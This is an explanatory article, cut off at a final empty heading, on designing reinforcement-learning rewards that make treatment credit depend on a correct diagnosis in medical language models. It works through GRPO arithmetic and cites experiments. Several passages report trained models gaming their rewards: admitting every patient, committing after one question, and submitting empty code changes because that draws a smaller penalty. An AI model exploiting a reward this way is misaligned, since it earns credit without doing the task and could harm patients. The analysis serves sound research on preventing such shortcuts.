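# Making reward depend on a correct diagnosis in reinforcement learning for medical decision support

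## What does it mean to tie a reward to a correct diagnosis?

Medical decision support is software that helps clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Developers now build some of it on large language models, and they train some of these models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tying the reward to a correct diagnosis means withholding credit for later steps, such as good treatment advice, whenever the model has named the wrong disease.

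The rule seems harsh, since the right treatment helps a patient even if the diagnosis was wrong. The case for it depends on how medical decisions relate to one another and how reinforcement learning uses rewards.

### The clinical chain

A medical decision has roughly four steps. The clinician gathers findings (the history, the examination, test results), infers a diagnosis, judges how severe the illness is, and chooses the management, which may be a drug, an operation, hospital admission or discharge. Each step is upstream of the steps that should depend on it, which are downstream. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which doctors form a hypothesis, order a test and revise the hypothesis until they are confident enough to act. The four-step sequence simplifies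 this cycle, but it still shows which steps should depend on which.

Chest pain shows why the order matters. According to *Prevalence of Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients Suspected for Pulmonary Embolism*, emergency doctors have to distinguish three dangerous causes in particular: acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related failure of the heart's blood supply), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and acute aortic syndromes, which include aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). About 15–25% of the patients whom emergency departments evaluate for acute chest pain have acute coronary syndrome. Others have acid reflux or a sore muscle. Doctors must also judge severity, and *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* points out that this includes recognizing the patients who can leave at once, because treating them as heart patients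 exposes them to drug side effects and radiation and fills beds.

A hypothetical patient has sudden, severe chest pain and an electrocardiogram that suggests a heart attack, but the true cause is an aortic dissection. The right decision is to admit the patient. Admission would also be right for a heart attack or a large clot in the lung, so a model can make the right decision without distinguishing between these causes. Failing to identify the cause can harm the patient later, when doctors choose a treatment. Dissection can mimic a heart attack, which doctors treat with clot-dissolving drugs, and according to *Type-A aortic dissection manifesting as acute inferior myocardial infarction*, these drugs significantly raise mortality in patients with a dissection.

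Getting "admit" right also takes little skill on average. *The RAPID-CTCA trial (Rapid Assessment of Potential Ischaemic Heart Disease with CTCA)*, a trial of early scans of the heart's arteries, reports that about 700,000 people a year come to emergency departments in England and Wales with chest pain, resulting in about 350,000 admissions. Based on these figures, which are roughly ten years old, a model that always chose "admit" would match the doctors' decisions half the time without using any patient information. In a training set built only from hospital stays, it would match them every time.

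### How a model learns from a score

The policy is the model being trained, which turns a case into actions or text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a case, from the first question to the final recommendation. A checker then determines whether the answer, or a step leading to it, is correct. In arithmetic the checker can compare two numbers, but in medicine it may have to recognize that two phrases name the same disease. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a training method for clinical diagnosis, uses a second language model to compare the policy's final diagnosis with the reference.

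*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the training formally. The policy writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The state is the case plus everything the policy has written so far, the action is the next token, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. The only medical criteria in this objective are those the designer has built into the reward.

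The algorithm that most concerns us is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method it replaced trains a second model, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same case instead and takes their average as the yardstick. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the method famous, drew 16. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

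advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy drifts from its starting point.

Suppose the policy attempts the chest-pain case four times. In rollout A, it requests a CT scan, diagnoses aortic dissection, rates it life-threatening and admits the patient. In rollout B, it checks only the electrocardiogram, diagnoses a heart attack, rates it life-threatening and admits the patient. In rollout C, it diagnoses a pulmonary embolism, rates it moderate and admits the patient. In rollout D, it diagnoses acid reflux, rates it mild and sends the patient home. If the reward is 1 for admitting and 0 otherwise, the four rewards are 1,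 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or +0.58, and D gets −1.73.

The algorithm applies the +0.58 to every token of rollout B. It therefore reinforces the misdiagnosis of a dissection as a heart attack along with the decision to admit the patient, and by exactly as much as it reinforces the correct diagnosis in rollout A. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) call this a credit assignment problem, because a single score at the end does not show which question or inference led to it.

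If D had also admitted, all four rewards would be 1. Each reward would equal the mean and the standard deviation would be zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard practice is to set the advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. The same happens when all four rewards are 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update on a case is proportional to the standard deviation of its group. The update is strongest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when the group is unanimous, which they call a silent group.

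### Five terms for rewards, and one patient

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final result, so it matters which step counts as final. In the example, it was the decision to admit. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use an earlier step, the diagnosis. Their reward is a fixed positive value for the right disease or a fixed negative value for the wrong one, minus the cost of the tests the model ordered. A would get the positive value and B, C and D the negative one, but a policy could maximize this reward without learning whom to admit.

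A process reward credits an intermediate step, such as rollout A's request for the scan. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point onwards. The reward can also come after the attempt ends. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), a judge scores the completed attempt on, among other things, whether the model collected the information that the decision required.

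Partial credit is reward for getting some components of an answer right. Rollout B gets the severity and the admission right but the disease wrong, so it might earn two thirds of the reward. Partial credit can also apply within a component. The colon cancer work gives substantial credit to treatments that are clinically equivalent to the one on record, because the oncologist's choice may not be the only defensible one. It deducts far more for the wrong class of treatment than for leaving out a secondary element.

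The last two terms concern how the pieces combine. An additive reward scores each component separately and sums the scores. *DeepSeek-R1* used a very plain one, a mark for the correct answer plus an equally weighted mark for the required format. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sums in the same way, with equal weight on the final classification and on how well the model called its specialized helper programs. A coupled reward, by contrast, pays for a downstream step only if the upstream step is correct. With one third of the marks each for diagnosis, severity and management, the four rollouts come out as follows, with the advantage in brackets:

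| Rollout | Outcome reward on admission | Additive reward | Coupled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dissection, life-threatening, admit | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: heart attack, life-threatening, admit | 1 (+0.58) | 2/3 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: pulmonary embolism, moderate, admit | 1 (+0.58) | 1/3 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: acid reflux, mild, send home | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.58) |

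Under the additive reward, B still scores above the group's average, so training reinforces its misdiagnosis, though less than it reinforces A. Under the coupled reward, B scores below the average, so training discourages the misdiagnosis. The coupled reward agrees with a reward on the diagnosis alone for these four attempts, but the two would differ on a fifth attempt that named the dissection, called it life-threatening and then sent the patient home. That attempt would earn full marks for diagnosis but only two thirds under the coupled reward.

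Designers also use the multiplication in the opposite direction, so that reasoning earns credit only if the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), which deals with choosing medical imaging, multiplies the similarity between the model's reasoning and a reference by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is not. *StructReward* (2026) does much the same outside medicine, so that a few matching steps cannot compensate for a wrong answer. These rewards stop a model from earning credit for plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, whereas a coupled reward in the sense used here stops it from earning credit for a suitable action based on the wrong diagnosis.

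### Shortcuts, lucky guesses and sensible caution

A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the upstream step the task was meant to teach. For chest pain, the obvious shortcut is to admit everyone. Murphy and Saenz list others, such as committing to a decision after a single question or settling on a broadly conservative action that does well enough on common cases. Their experiments, like others described later, produced policies of this sort.

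A lucky guess differs from a shortcut, which keeps earning reward across patients. A rollout that requests no tests and simply writes "aortic dissection, life-threatening, admit" earns full marks for this patient under all three rewards in the table, including the coupled one. The same diagnosis would be wrong for the next patient with the same complaint but a different cause. However, GRPO reinforces a lucky rollout exactly as it would a well-reasoned one, so the guess can become a shortcut if dissections are common in the training cases. Pan and colleagues note that language models do reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and that this is the main argument for scoring steps as well as answers. Tying treatment credit to the diagnosis does not prevent lucky guesses from being rewarded, because the guessed step is the diagnosis itself.

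Sensible caution is harder to tell from a shortcut, because both can lead to the same decision to admit a patient. *The RAPID-CTCA trial (Rapid Assessment of Potential Ischaemic Heart Disease with CTCA)* reports that most patients admitted to British hospitals with suspected acute coronary syndrome go home without a confirmed diagnosis of it. Those admissions are not all errors. Emergency departments mistakenly discharge about 2–5% of patients who show signs of a heart attack, according to *Prevalence of Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients Suspected for Pulmonary Embolism*, and it is reasonable to keep a patient overnight to avoid that. A doctor who admits a patient without a firm diagnosis has still gathered the findings, and they have not ruled out a dangerous cause.

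Once tests have made the dangerous causes unlikely, the careful doctor sends the patient home, but the policy that has learned the shortcut still admits him. A checker that only compares disease labels cannot detect this difference. If a rollout concludes "dissection or heart attack, admit and scan", a strict checker may mark the diagnosis wrong. The coupled reward is then zero, even though this is probably the best advice available at that point.

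### The price of a strict reward

A stricter reward closes shortcuts, but it also gives the model less to learn from. A group of rollouts provides no learning signal when they all earn the same reward. If the policy gets a case right with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, the formula that Bay and Yearick use. Suppose the policy names the dissection in one attempt out of twenty. All the rollouts in a group of eight will then miss it 66% of the time, and a coupled reward will give them all zero. The figure is 44% with the 16 rollouts of *DeepSeek-R1* and 4% with the 64 of *DeepSeekMath*, which take eight times as much computation as a group of eight. If the policy never names the disease, no group size helps. Murphy and Saenz make the general point that training cannot reliably amplify behaviour that the policy never produces.

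Lenient rewards can also stop providing a training signal. Once the policy admits the patient in 95% of its attempts, 66% of groups of eight attempts consist entirely of admissions. A reward based only on admission then gives the policy almost nothing more to learn from patients like this one, and the diagnosis can stay as bad as it was.

A common remedy, used in *DAPO* (2025), is to sample extra cases and discard those on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong. This keeps each training batch full of usable comparisons, but it does little for the hard case because the missed dissection is among those discarded. Adding a second component to the reward does more, since it can separate rollouts that the first component scores alike, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows in a short derivation. In the clinical chain, the obvious second component is credit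 for the downstream steps, but that makes the shortcut available again. If A drops out of the group above, an additive reward still ranks B, C and D by severity and admission, even though all three have the wrong diagnosis. The coupled reward avoids this ranking, but it gives B and D the same zero, although B admitted the patient and D sent him home with a torn aorta.

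## How does a coupled reward change what the model is paid to learn?

Let D be 1 if the checker accepts a rollout's diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and let M be defined the same way for management. The formulas leave out severity because it would behave just as M does. The positive weights a and b set how much diagnosis and management each count toward the reward.

The additive reward is aD + bM. The coupled reward is aD + bDM, where the product DM equals 1 only when the diagnosis and the treatment are both correct. A stricter, all-or-nothing reward is DM alone. It gives no separate credit for the diagnosis, so a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong treatment gets zero reward, as does a wrong diagnosis.

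There are softer forms too. A capped bonus gives some credit for good management after a wrong diagnosis, but never more than a ceiling c that lies below b:

aD + bDM + c(1 − D)M

Setting c = 0 gives the coupled reward, and setting c = b gives the additive one. Adding a penalty for skipping the upstream step to the additive reward gives aD + bM − kS, where k is the size of the penalty and S is 1 if the model went straight to management without gathering any findings and 0 otherwise.

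### Two invented policies

The following numbers are invented. Policy A admits every patient. It also names a disease, but without using the findings, and it is right 10% of the time. Admission is the right management in 70% of cases, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Policy B works from the findings and diagnoses 30% of cases correctly. Its management is right in 80% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 30% after a wrong one. (These are whole policies, unrelated to the single rollouts lettered A to D earlier.)

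A gets both parts right in 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% of cases. B gets both right in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, and it also chooses the right management after a wrong diagnosis in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%, which makes 45% correct management in all. With a = b = 0.5, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | aD + bM | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Coupled | aD + bDM | 0.085 | 0.27 |
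| All-or-nothing | DM | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Capped bonus, c = 0.25 | aD + bDM + c(1 − D)M | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Skipping penalty, k = 0.1 | aD + bM − kS | 0.30 | 0.375 |

Only the additive reward ranks A, the policy that admits everyone, above B. B's lead in the last row is fragile because it assumes that A always skips the upstream step and B never does. A can avoid the penalty by ordering one test and ignoring the result, which brings its reward back to 0.40. The capped bonus is more robust because B stays ahead for any ceiling below 0.44, so in this example a small reduction from the full credit of 0.5 is enough.

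To see why the order flips, subtract the coupled reward from the additive one. What remains is b(1 − D)M, the credit for right management on a wrong diagnosis. Let u be the share of cases in which a policy earns it, which is 63% for A and 21% for B. Coupling therefore costs A 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.315 and costs B only 0.105. A's lead under the additive reward was 0.025, far less than the difference between those two losses. In general, if V is a policy's average additive reward, coupling reverses a lead of A over B exactly when

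0 < V(A) − V(B) < b(u_A − u_B)

So A must start ahead, and its lead must be smaller than b times the extra management credit it receives without a supporting diagnosis.

A designer could also put B ahead without coupling, by giving the diagnosis more weight. Under the additive reward, A leads only while a × (0.30 − 0.10) is less than b × (0.70 − 0.45), that is, while a/b is below 1.25. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B scores 0.36 and A scores 0.34. But the threshold depends on the mix of cases. If admission were right for 95% of patients and B performed as before, a/b would have to exceed 2.5 for B to lead, so the diagnosis would need more than 71% of the total weight. Under the coupled reward, B leads at any positive weights because it more often gets the diagnosis right and more often gets both parts right together.

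B is still not the better system to put in a hospital, because it manages 45% of patients correctly and A manages 70%. If B's rates of correct management after right and wrong diagnoses stayed the same, it would have to diagnose 80% of cases correctly to match A's management. Anyone who chooses the coupled reward is counting on further training to raise B's diagnostic accuracy to that level.

### What a small improvement earns

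Training changes a policy in small steps rather than choosing between finished policies, so what matters is how much reward a small improvement adds. Suppose policy A learns to diagnose one more case in a hundred correctly and still admits everyone. Its additive reward rises by 0.005, which is only the direct credit for the diagnosis, since A admits every patient whatever disease it names. Its coupled reward rises by 0.0085, because each newly correct diagnosis also lets A receive credit for the admission, which was already right 70% of the time.

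For management, by contrast, the additive reward gives the larger incentive. If A chose the right management for one more patient in a hundred, regardless of diagnosis, it would gain 0.005 under the additive reward but only 0.0005 under the coupled one, because nine in ten of those improvements would follow a wrong diagnosis and receive no reward. Coupling therefore delays most learning about management until the diagnoses are good. This order makes sense if management should depend on the diagnosis, but it is wasteful if the policy could have learned safe management sooner.

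### A hard case in a group of eight

The postponement can last indefinitely. If the policy diagnoses a case correctly in 2% of its rollouts, the probability that a group of eight contains no correct diagnosis is 0.98^8, or about 85%. Under the coupled reward, no rollout in such a group receives any reward, so the case supplies no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. With 16 rollouts the probability is 72%, and a 95% chance of at least one correct diagnosis requires 149. The all-or-nothing reward is slightly worse. If management is right after 80% of the correct diagnoses, only 1.6% of rollouts receive any reward, and 88% of groups of eight supply no gradient.

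*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same problem with the condition reversed. In its example, an agent has to fill in and submit a form. If filling in the fields earns credit by itself, the agent can collect that credit without ever submitting, so the guide makes the credit depend on submission. It recommends this hard condition once the model succeeds some of the time, but advises against it at a "cold start", when nearly every attempt fails and so loses its intermediate credit.

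About 14% of groups have exactly one correct diagnosis among the eight. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so with seven zeros and one positive reward, the size of that reward cancels out. The lone success gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earned 0.5 for a correct diagnosis with the wrong treatment or 1 for getting both right. The policy therefore needs a group with at least two correct diagnoses to learn anything about management from a coupled reward. On this case, 1% of groups have them, compared with 74% at policy B's rate of 30%.

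Dividing by the standard deviation also undermines the capped bonus. In the 85% of groups without a correct diagnosis, every reward is either 0 or c, and the division cancels c. A cap of 0.01 therefore produces exactly the same advantages as the full 0.5, so on hard cases the capped bonus reinforces indiscriminate admission as strongly as the additive reward does, however small the cap is. The cap works as intended only if the algorithm subtracts the group's average without rescaling the result.

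An additive reward almost always provides a training signal here. If management is right in half of the rollouts, independently of the diagnosis, all eight rollouts get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups. In most of the other groups, though, the rollouts differ only in management, so the model gets plenty of training on the case but almost none on the diagnosis.

### Extra reward that leaves the ranking alone

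Long before language models, the standard answer to scarce rewards in reinforcement learning was reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way to guide the learner. The learner may then collect the small rewards without reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its destination. If each move in the right direction also earns 3 points, riding in circles scores higher than reaching the destination, because moves back carry no extra penalty. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment quoted in the slides, a simulated cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

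The slides explain a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which shows how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says roughly how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal give 3 points for a move forwards and take 3 away for a move back, so a full circle earns nothing extra.

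The proof that this is safe is short when γ is 1. Add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt:

[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + [Φ(sT) − Φ(sT−1)] = Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

The terms in between cancel, and the theorem requires the final state to have potential zero in this undiscounted setting, so the total is −Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. The theorem's converse, as restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that among bonuses attached to transitions, only this form preserves the best policy in every environment, apart from a positive rescaling of the reward. Another kind of bonus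 may still preserve the best policy in a particular environment, but a designer would have to know something about that environment to be sure.

In the clinical chain, suppose the basic reward is M alone, and the potential is 0.5 while the model's working diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise, with the potential always 0 at the end of the rollout. A rollout gains 0.5 when the model writes down the right disease and loses it at the end, so its total is the same as without shaping. Policy A still averages 0.70 and policy B 0.45. Shaping doesn't help here because it preserves whatever ranking the basic reward produces, including one that favours a shortcut.

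Coupling is meant to reorder policies, so it cannot guarantee that their order stays the same. Relative to the additive reward, it lowers A's reward by 0.315 and B's by 0.105, whereas a potential would have changed both by the same amount. Coupling may also displace a policy that should have ranked first. For example (again with invented numbers), a patient's findings might fit a heart attack with probability 60% and an aortic dissection with probability 40%, and the model cannot tell which it is. Giving a clot-dissolving drug at once is right only for the heart attack, while scanning first is right in 90% of cases of either disease. Judged on management alone, scanning wins by 0.90 to 0.60. Under the coupled reward with equal weights, a model that names the heart attack averages 0.60 if it gives the drug and 0.57 if it scans. The drug is dangerous if the patient has a dissection, but in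 that case the diagnosis is wrong and the coupled reward is zero whatever the model does. The coupled reward therefore favors the management that would be best if the diagnosis were certain.

Proper shaping has no effect in the basic version of GRPO, which scores only whole rollouts. It adds the same constant to every rollout of a case, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. The advantages stay the same, so groups that gave no learning signal before shaping still give none. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step.

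Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) built such a version for prescribing in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*. Their model edits a patient's medication list one drug at a time. The potential of a list is its overlap with the drugs the doctors prescribed, minus penalties for harmful interactions and for drugs outside the permitted candidates. The overlap is the number of drugs in both lists divided by the number in either. If the doctors prescribed four drugs and the model's list consists of two of them, the overlap is 2/4. Adding a third correct drug raises it to 3/4, for a reward of 0.25, and then adding an incorrect one lowers it to 3/5, for a reward of −0.15. Ordinary GRPO would give both drugs the score of the finished list.

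Fan and colleagues prove that rewarding these differences has the same best policy as rewarding the finished list, since the differences add up to the list's total score. The training formula, however, adds each drug's own difference directly to the advantage of the words that name it, without counting what the choice makes possible later. This update is a reasonable way to sharpen the signal, but the proof concerns only the total and does not show that the update leads to the best policy. The diagnosis is also part of the input in this task, so the work shows how to spread credit along a chain but cannot show whether a model would learn to diagnose.

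In principle, a designer could add potential-based shaping to the coupled reward. The coupled reward would then determine the ranking, and the potential would provide some signal on the way to a rare diagnosis. According to the slides, the ideal potential is the best expected reward still obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy, but that value isn't readily available for an unfinished diagnostic work-up.

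### The same design in computer programming

The closest controlled comparison of these reward forms comes from programming. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs that are both correct and fast. Correctness corresponds to the diagnosis and speed to management, because a fast program isn't useful if its answers are wrong. Every run trained on about 1,000 competition problems for 10,000 steps, using a modified form of GRPO. The researchers then measured, on 302 other problems, how often a single attempt was correct, and how often it was both correct and in the faster half of human solutions.

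The additive blend gives partial reward to fast programs that are wrong. The coupled "two-gate" reward gives −1 to every incorrect program and credit for speed only to correct ones. The all-or-nothing "collapsed" reward merges both demands into a single pass or fail. The table gives percentages for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the larger CWM 32B. In the three lower rows, a program had to rank well against human solutions to earn credit for speed.

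| Reward | 7B: correct | 7B: correct and fast | 32B: correct | 32B: correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 71.5 | 35.6 |
| Additive | 35.8 | 25.4 | 68.3 | 49.9 |
| Coupled | 47.6 | 29.8 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 46.2 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 50.4 |

On the smaller model, the additive reward had the effect expected from the formulas. Compared with rewarding correctness only, it increased speed somewhat but lowered correctness by about 11 points. The coupled reward did better than the additive reward on both measures. Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their runs and estimated that two single runs of this model must differ by about 2 points for the difference to be meaningful, so the 11-point drop is too large to be explained by chance. When only speed was rewarded, the model ended up producing no correct programs.

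On the larger model the advantage nearly disappears. The coupled reward is 2.1 points ahead on correctness, just outside the range expected from chance, and 1.7 points behind on correct and fast programs, which is within that range. One likely reason is that the larger model writes a correct program about 70% of the time, so an additive reward has far fewer wrong programs to credit (u is smaller, in the notation of the two policies). But the models also differ in their earlier training, and CWM may have seen some of the problems before, which could also explain the result. Still, the result suggests that coupling matters most for models that often get the upstream step wrong. Coupling also produces the most silent groups for these models.

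The choice between coupled and all-or-nothing rewards made little difference here, with the 7B model's scores under the two within chance of each other. In a version of the experiment whose speed tests left out the slowest workloads, all-or-nothing scored 3 points higher on programs that were both correct and fast. The separate credit for a correct program, the counterpart of aD, did not visibly help, and neither did increasing it. In a variant with finely graded speed credit, the researchers raised the share of the reward that depends on correctness from a half to three quarters. Correctness went from 47.6% to 46.4%, and the share of correct and fast programs fell from 24.3% to 21.4%.

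Silent groups were a practical problem throughout. At the start of one 7B run, 40–50% of groups carried no signal under a pass-or-fail reward that required programs to be both correct and fast. The researchers sampled more attempts per problem and used larger batches. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, partly because one accidental difference in timing could otherwise dominate a group. Over all of training, the strict reward raised the share of skipped batches from 25% to about 32% for the 7B model, but lowered it by a tenth for the 32B model. The larger model had been solving many easy problems on every attempt, which also makes a group silent, and the speed requirement gave those attempts different rewards again. A coupled reward should have the same effect on cases that a medical model always diagnoses correctly, as long as its management still varies.

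Some of this will not carry over to medicine. Programs can be tested far more reliably than diagnoses can be checked, and when the checker wrongly rejects a diagnosis, a coupled reward also withholds all credit for the steps that follow. The right treatment can also help a patient whose disease the model has misnamed, whereas a fast program that gives wrong answers is useless. Finally, the 7B model, which had already had extra training on worked solutions, ended up solving nearly half of the test problems. That is far above the success rate for a disease that the model names correctly in one attempt out of fifty.

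One experiment is less encouraging about cases where success is rare. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a model to repair faults in real software projects over many turns. Each well-formed command earned a reward of 0.1, a repair that passed the tests earned 10, and one that failed them earned 0. The model lost 1 point for submitting without having changed anything and 2 for never submitting. When the researchers added up all these rewards, the share of tasks the model carried through to a submission fell from 47.6% before training to 1.4% after 100 steps. When they counted the small rewards only for attempts that had submitted an actual change, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 steps and was 80.6% after 100.

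The model repaired 0.2% of faults before training and the same share at every later measurement with the conditional reward. After 100 steps it was changing the code in only 17.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than at the start, so most of its new submissions must have been empty. An empty submission is penalized one point less than no submission, and the model had probably learned that difference. Sun and colleagues also used a condition that was easy to meet, since any change to the code satisfied it, whether or not the change repaired the fault. The medical counterpart would be a reward that makes credit for treatment available as soon as the model names any disease.

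## What do models learn when only the final decision is rewarded?

A model rewarded only for its final decision can learn shortcuts. To test whether a medical model does, Murphy and Saenz built simulated clinics in which they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions and compare it with what a trained model did.

### Three simulated tasks

In each task, the policy starts with an incomplete case. At every turn it either asks about one finding, which the simulator reports as present or absent, or commits to an action, which ends the case.

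In refill triage, a patient requests more of a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The policy can check 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it approves, changes, refuses or escalates the request. In acute diagnostics, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the policy can check 18 findings before choosing one of five actions, which range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In dosing, the policy can check six findings before choosing no, reduced or full-strength treatment against blood clots for a patient who may be at risk of clotting, bleeding or both.

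The reward is the utility of the action minus a small charge for each question:

R = U(μ, a) − 0.03n

Here μ is the patient's hidden state (how severe the illness is or, in dosing, the combination of clotting and bleeding risk), a is the action and n is the number of questions. The researchers set the utilities U by hand. In one chest-pain case, the best policy starts emergency treatment after four questions reveal a raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), an abnormal electrocardiogram, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure. The action adds 0.95 and the four questions subtract 0.12, which leaves 0.83.

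Murphy and Saenz chose every probability in the simulator, so they could compute an exact oracle, a policy that no other can beat on average. Before each question, the oracle calculates how the possible answers would change the best action, and it stops when no remaining question is worth 0.03. In diagnostics, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 simulated cases per task, with eight rollouts per group and 60 training steps. They then ran it 12 times on each of 60 new cases and counted a case as "supported" if at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward. This standard is lenient, since a policy that succeeds in one attempt out of five will meet it on 93% of cases.

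### A better average from fewer questions

The table gives the results for diagnostics. All rows use the same reward at test time, whatever extra reward the policy received in training. The action utility column adds the penalties for asking questions back to the average reward, so it measures the quality of decisions regardless of how many questions the policy asked.

| Training | Average reward | Questions | Utility of the action | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate cases supported |
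|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 0.326 | 0.160 | 26% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 0.340 | 0.098 | 38% |
| With information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 0.375 | 0.157 | 67% |
| Separate exploration, step 40 | 0.329 | 4.4 | 0.461 | 0.248 | 63% |
| Separate exploration, step 60 | 0.304 | 5.0 | 0.454 | 0.158 | 74% |

Training on the outcome reward raised the average by 0.034, of which roughly 0.020 came from asking fewer questions and 0.014 from choosing better actions. The trained policy asked fewer than half as many questions as the oracle, and its reward on high-risk cases fell by more than a third.

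One of those cases is a patient with abdominal pain who needs emergency treatment. The oracle gathers four findings and then starts the treatment. In half of its attempts, the trained policy asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. Murphy and Saenz use three terms for the faults in this behaviour. Premature commitment is acting before obtaining the findings that would support the decision. One-question collapse is habitually doing this after a single question. Hedging is overusing an intermediate action, here admission, that does well enough on common cases.

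GRPO's arithmetic probably encourages this. Suppose all eight rollouts of a case admit the patient, seven after three questions and one after a single question. The decision has the same utility each time, so the short rollout scores 0.06 higher only because it asked fewer questions. As the only higher-scoring rollout in a group of eight, it still gets the advantage of +2.65 calculated earlier. Now suppose that in a high-risk case seven rollouts ask one question and admit, scoring 0.17 each, and one finds the emergency and scores 0.83. Its advantage is also +2.65, although it scored 0.66 higher than the others. Only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk patients, and the training cases came from the same simulator, so groups that reward brevity would be far more common than groups that reward recognizing an emergency.

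The test set has only two high-risk cases, so the decline on them is suggestive at best. The untrained model solved one of the two at least once in 12 attempts. Murphy and Saenz trained the outcome-only policy three times from different random seeds, and one of the resulting models could no longer solve that case, while the other two still could. The fall in the number of questions is much better established, because it was measured across all 60 cases and was similar in all three runs.

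### Paying for informative questions

Murphy and Saenz then added a process reward for questions that reduce uncertainty. During training, the simulator keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates it after every answer. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the state still is:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is 0 when one state is certain and 0.69 when two states are equally likely. The credit for a question is how much its answer lowers H, so a repeated question gets none. A weight λ (0.2 in diagnostics) sets how much this credit counts relative to the utility and the penalty for asking a question.

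Averaged over three runs, the credit raised the test reward to 0.313, but the runs with and without it overlap on that measure. The stronger evidence is that supported moderate cases rose from 38% to 67%, though this is based on 35 patients. For these patients, another finding often changes the best action. Reward on the high-risk cases returned to about its level before training. The policy still asked only 2.1 questions, and most of its improvement came from better actions.

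Another version trained questioning and deciding separately. In the first phase, the model could only ask questions, and it was rewarded for gathering findings that reveal the hidden state. In the second, it chose an action using only those findings and was rewarded according to the action's utility. After 40 training steps, this policy had the best high-risk results of any version, but Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint by looking at the test cases. By step 60, the high-risk advantage had disappeared and the number of questions had risen to 5.0, well above the oracle's. The share of low-risk patients on whom the policy could match the oracle fell from 48% to 4%, because it kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

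Even so, this policy chose better actions than the others, and only the penalties for asking questions lower its average. With both policies unchanged, the final exploration policy would overtake the one trained with information credit if the penalty per question were below about 0.027. The comparison therefore depends on a penalty that the researchers made up and on a single training run of the exploration method.

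### Certainty and good decisions

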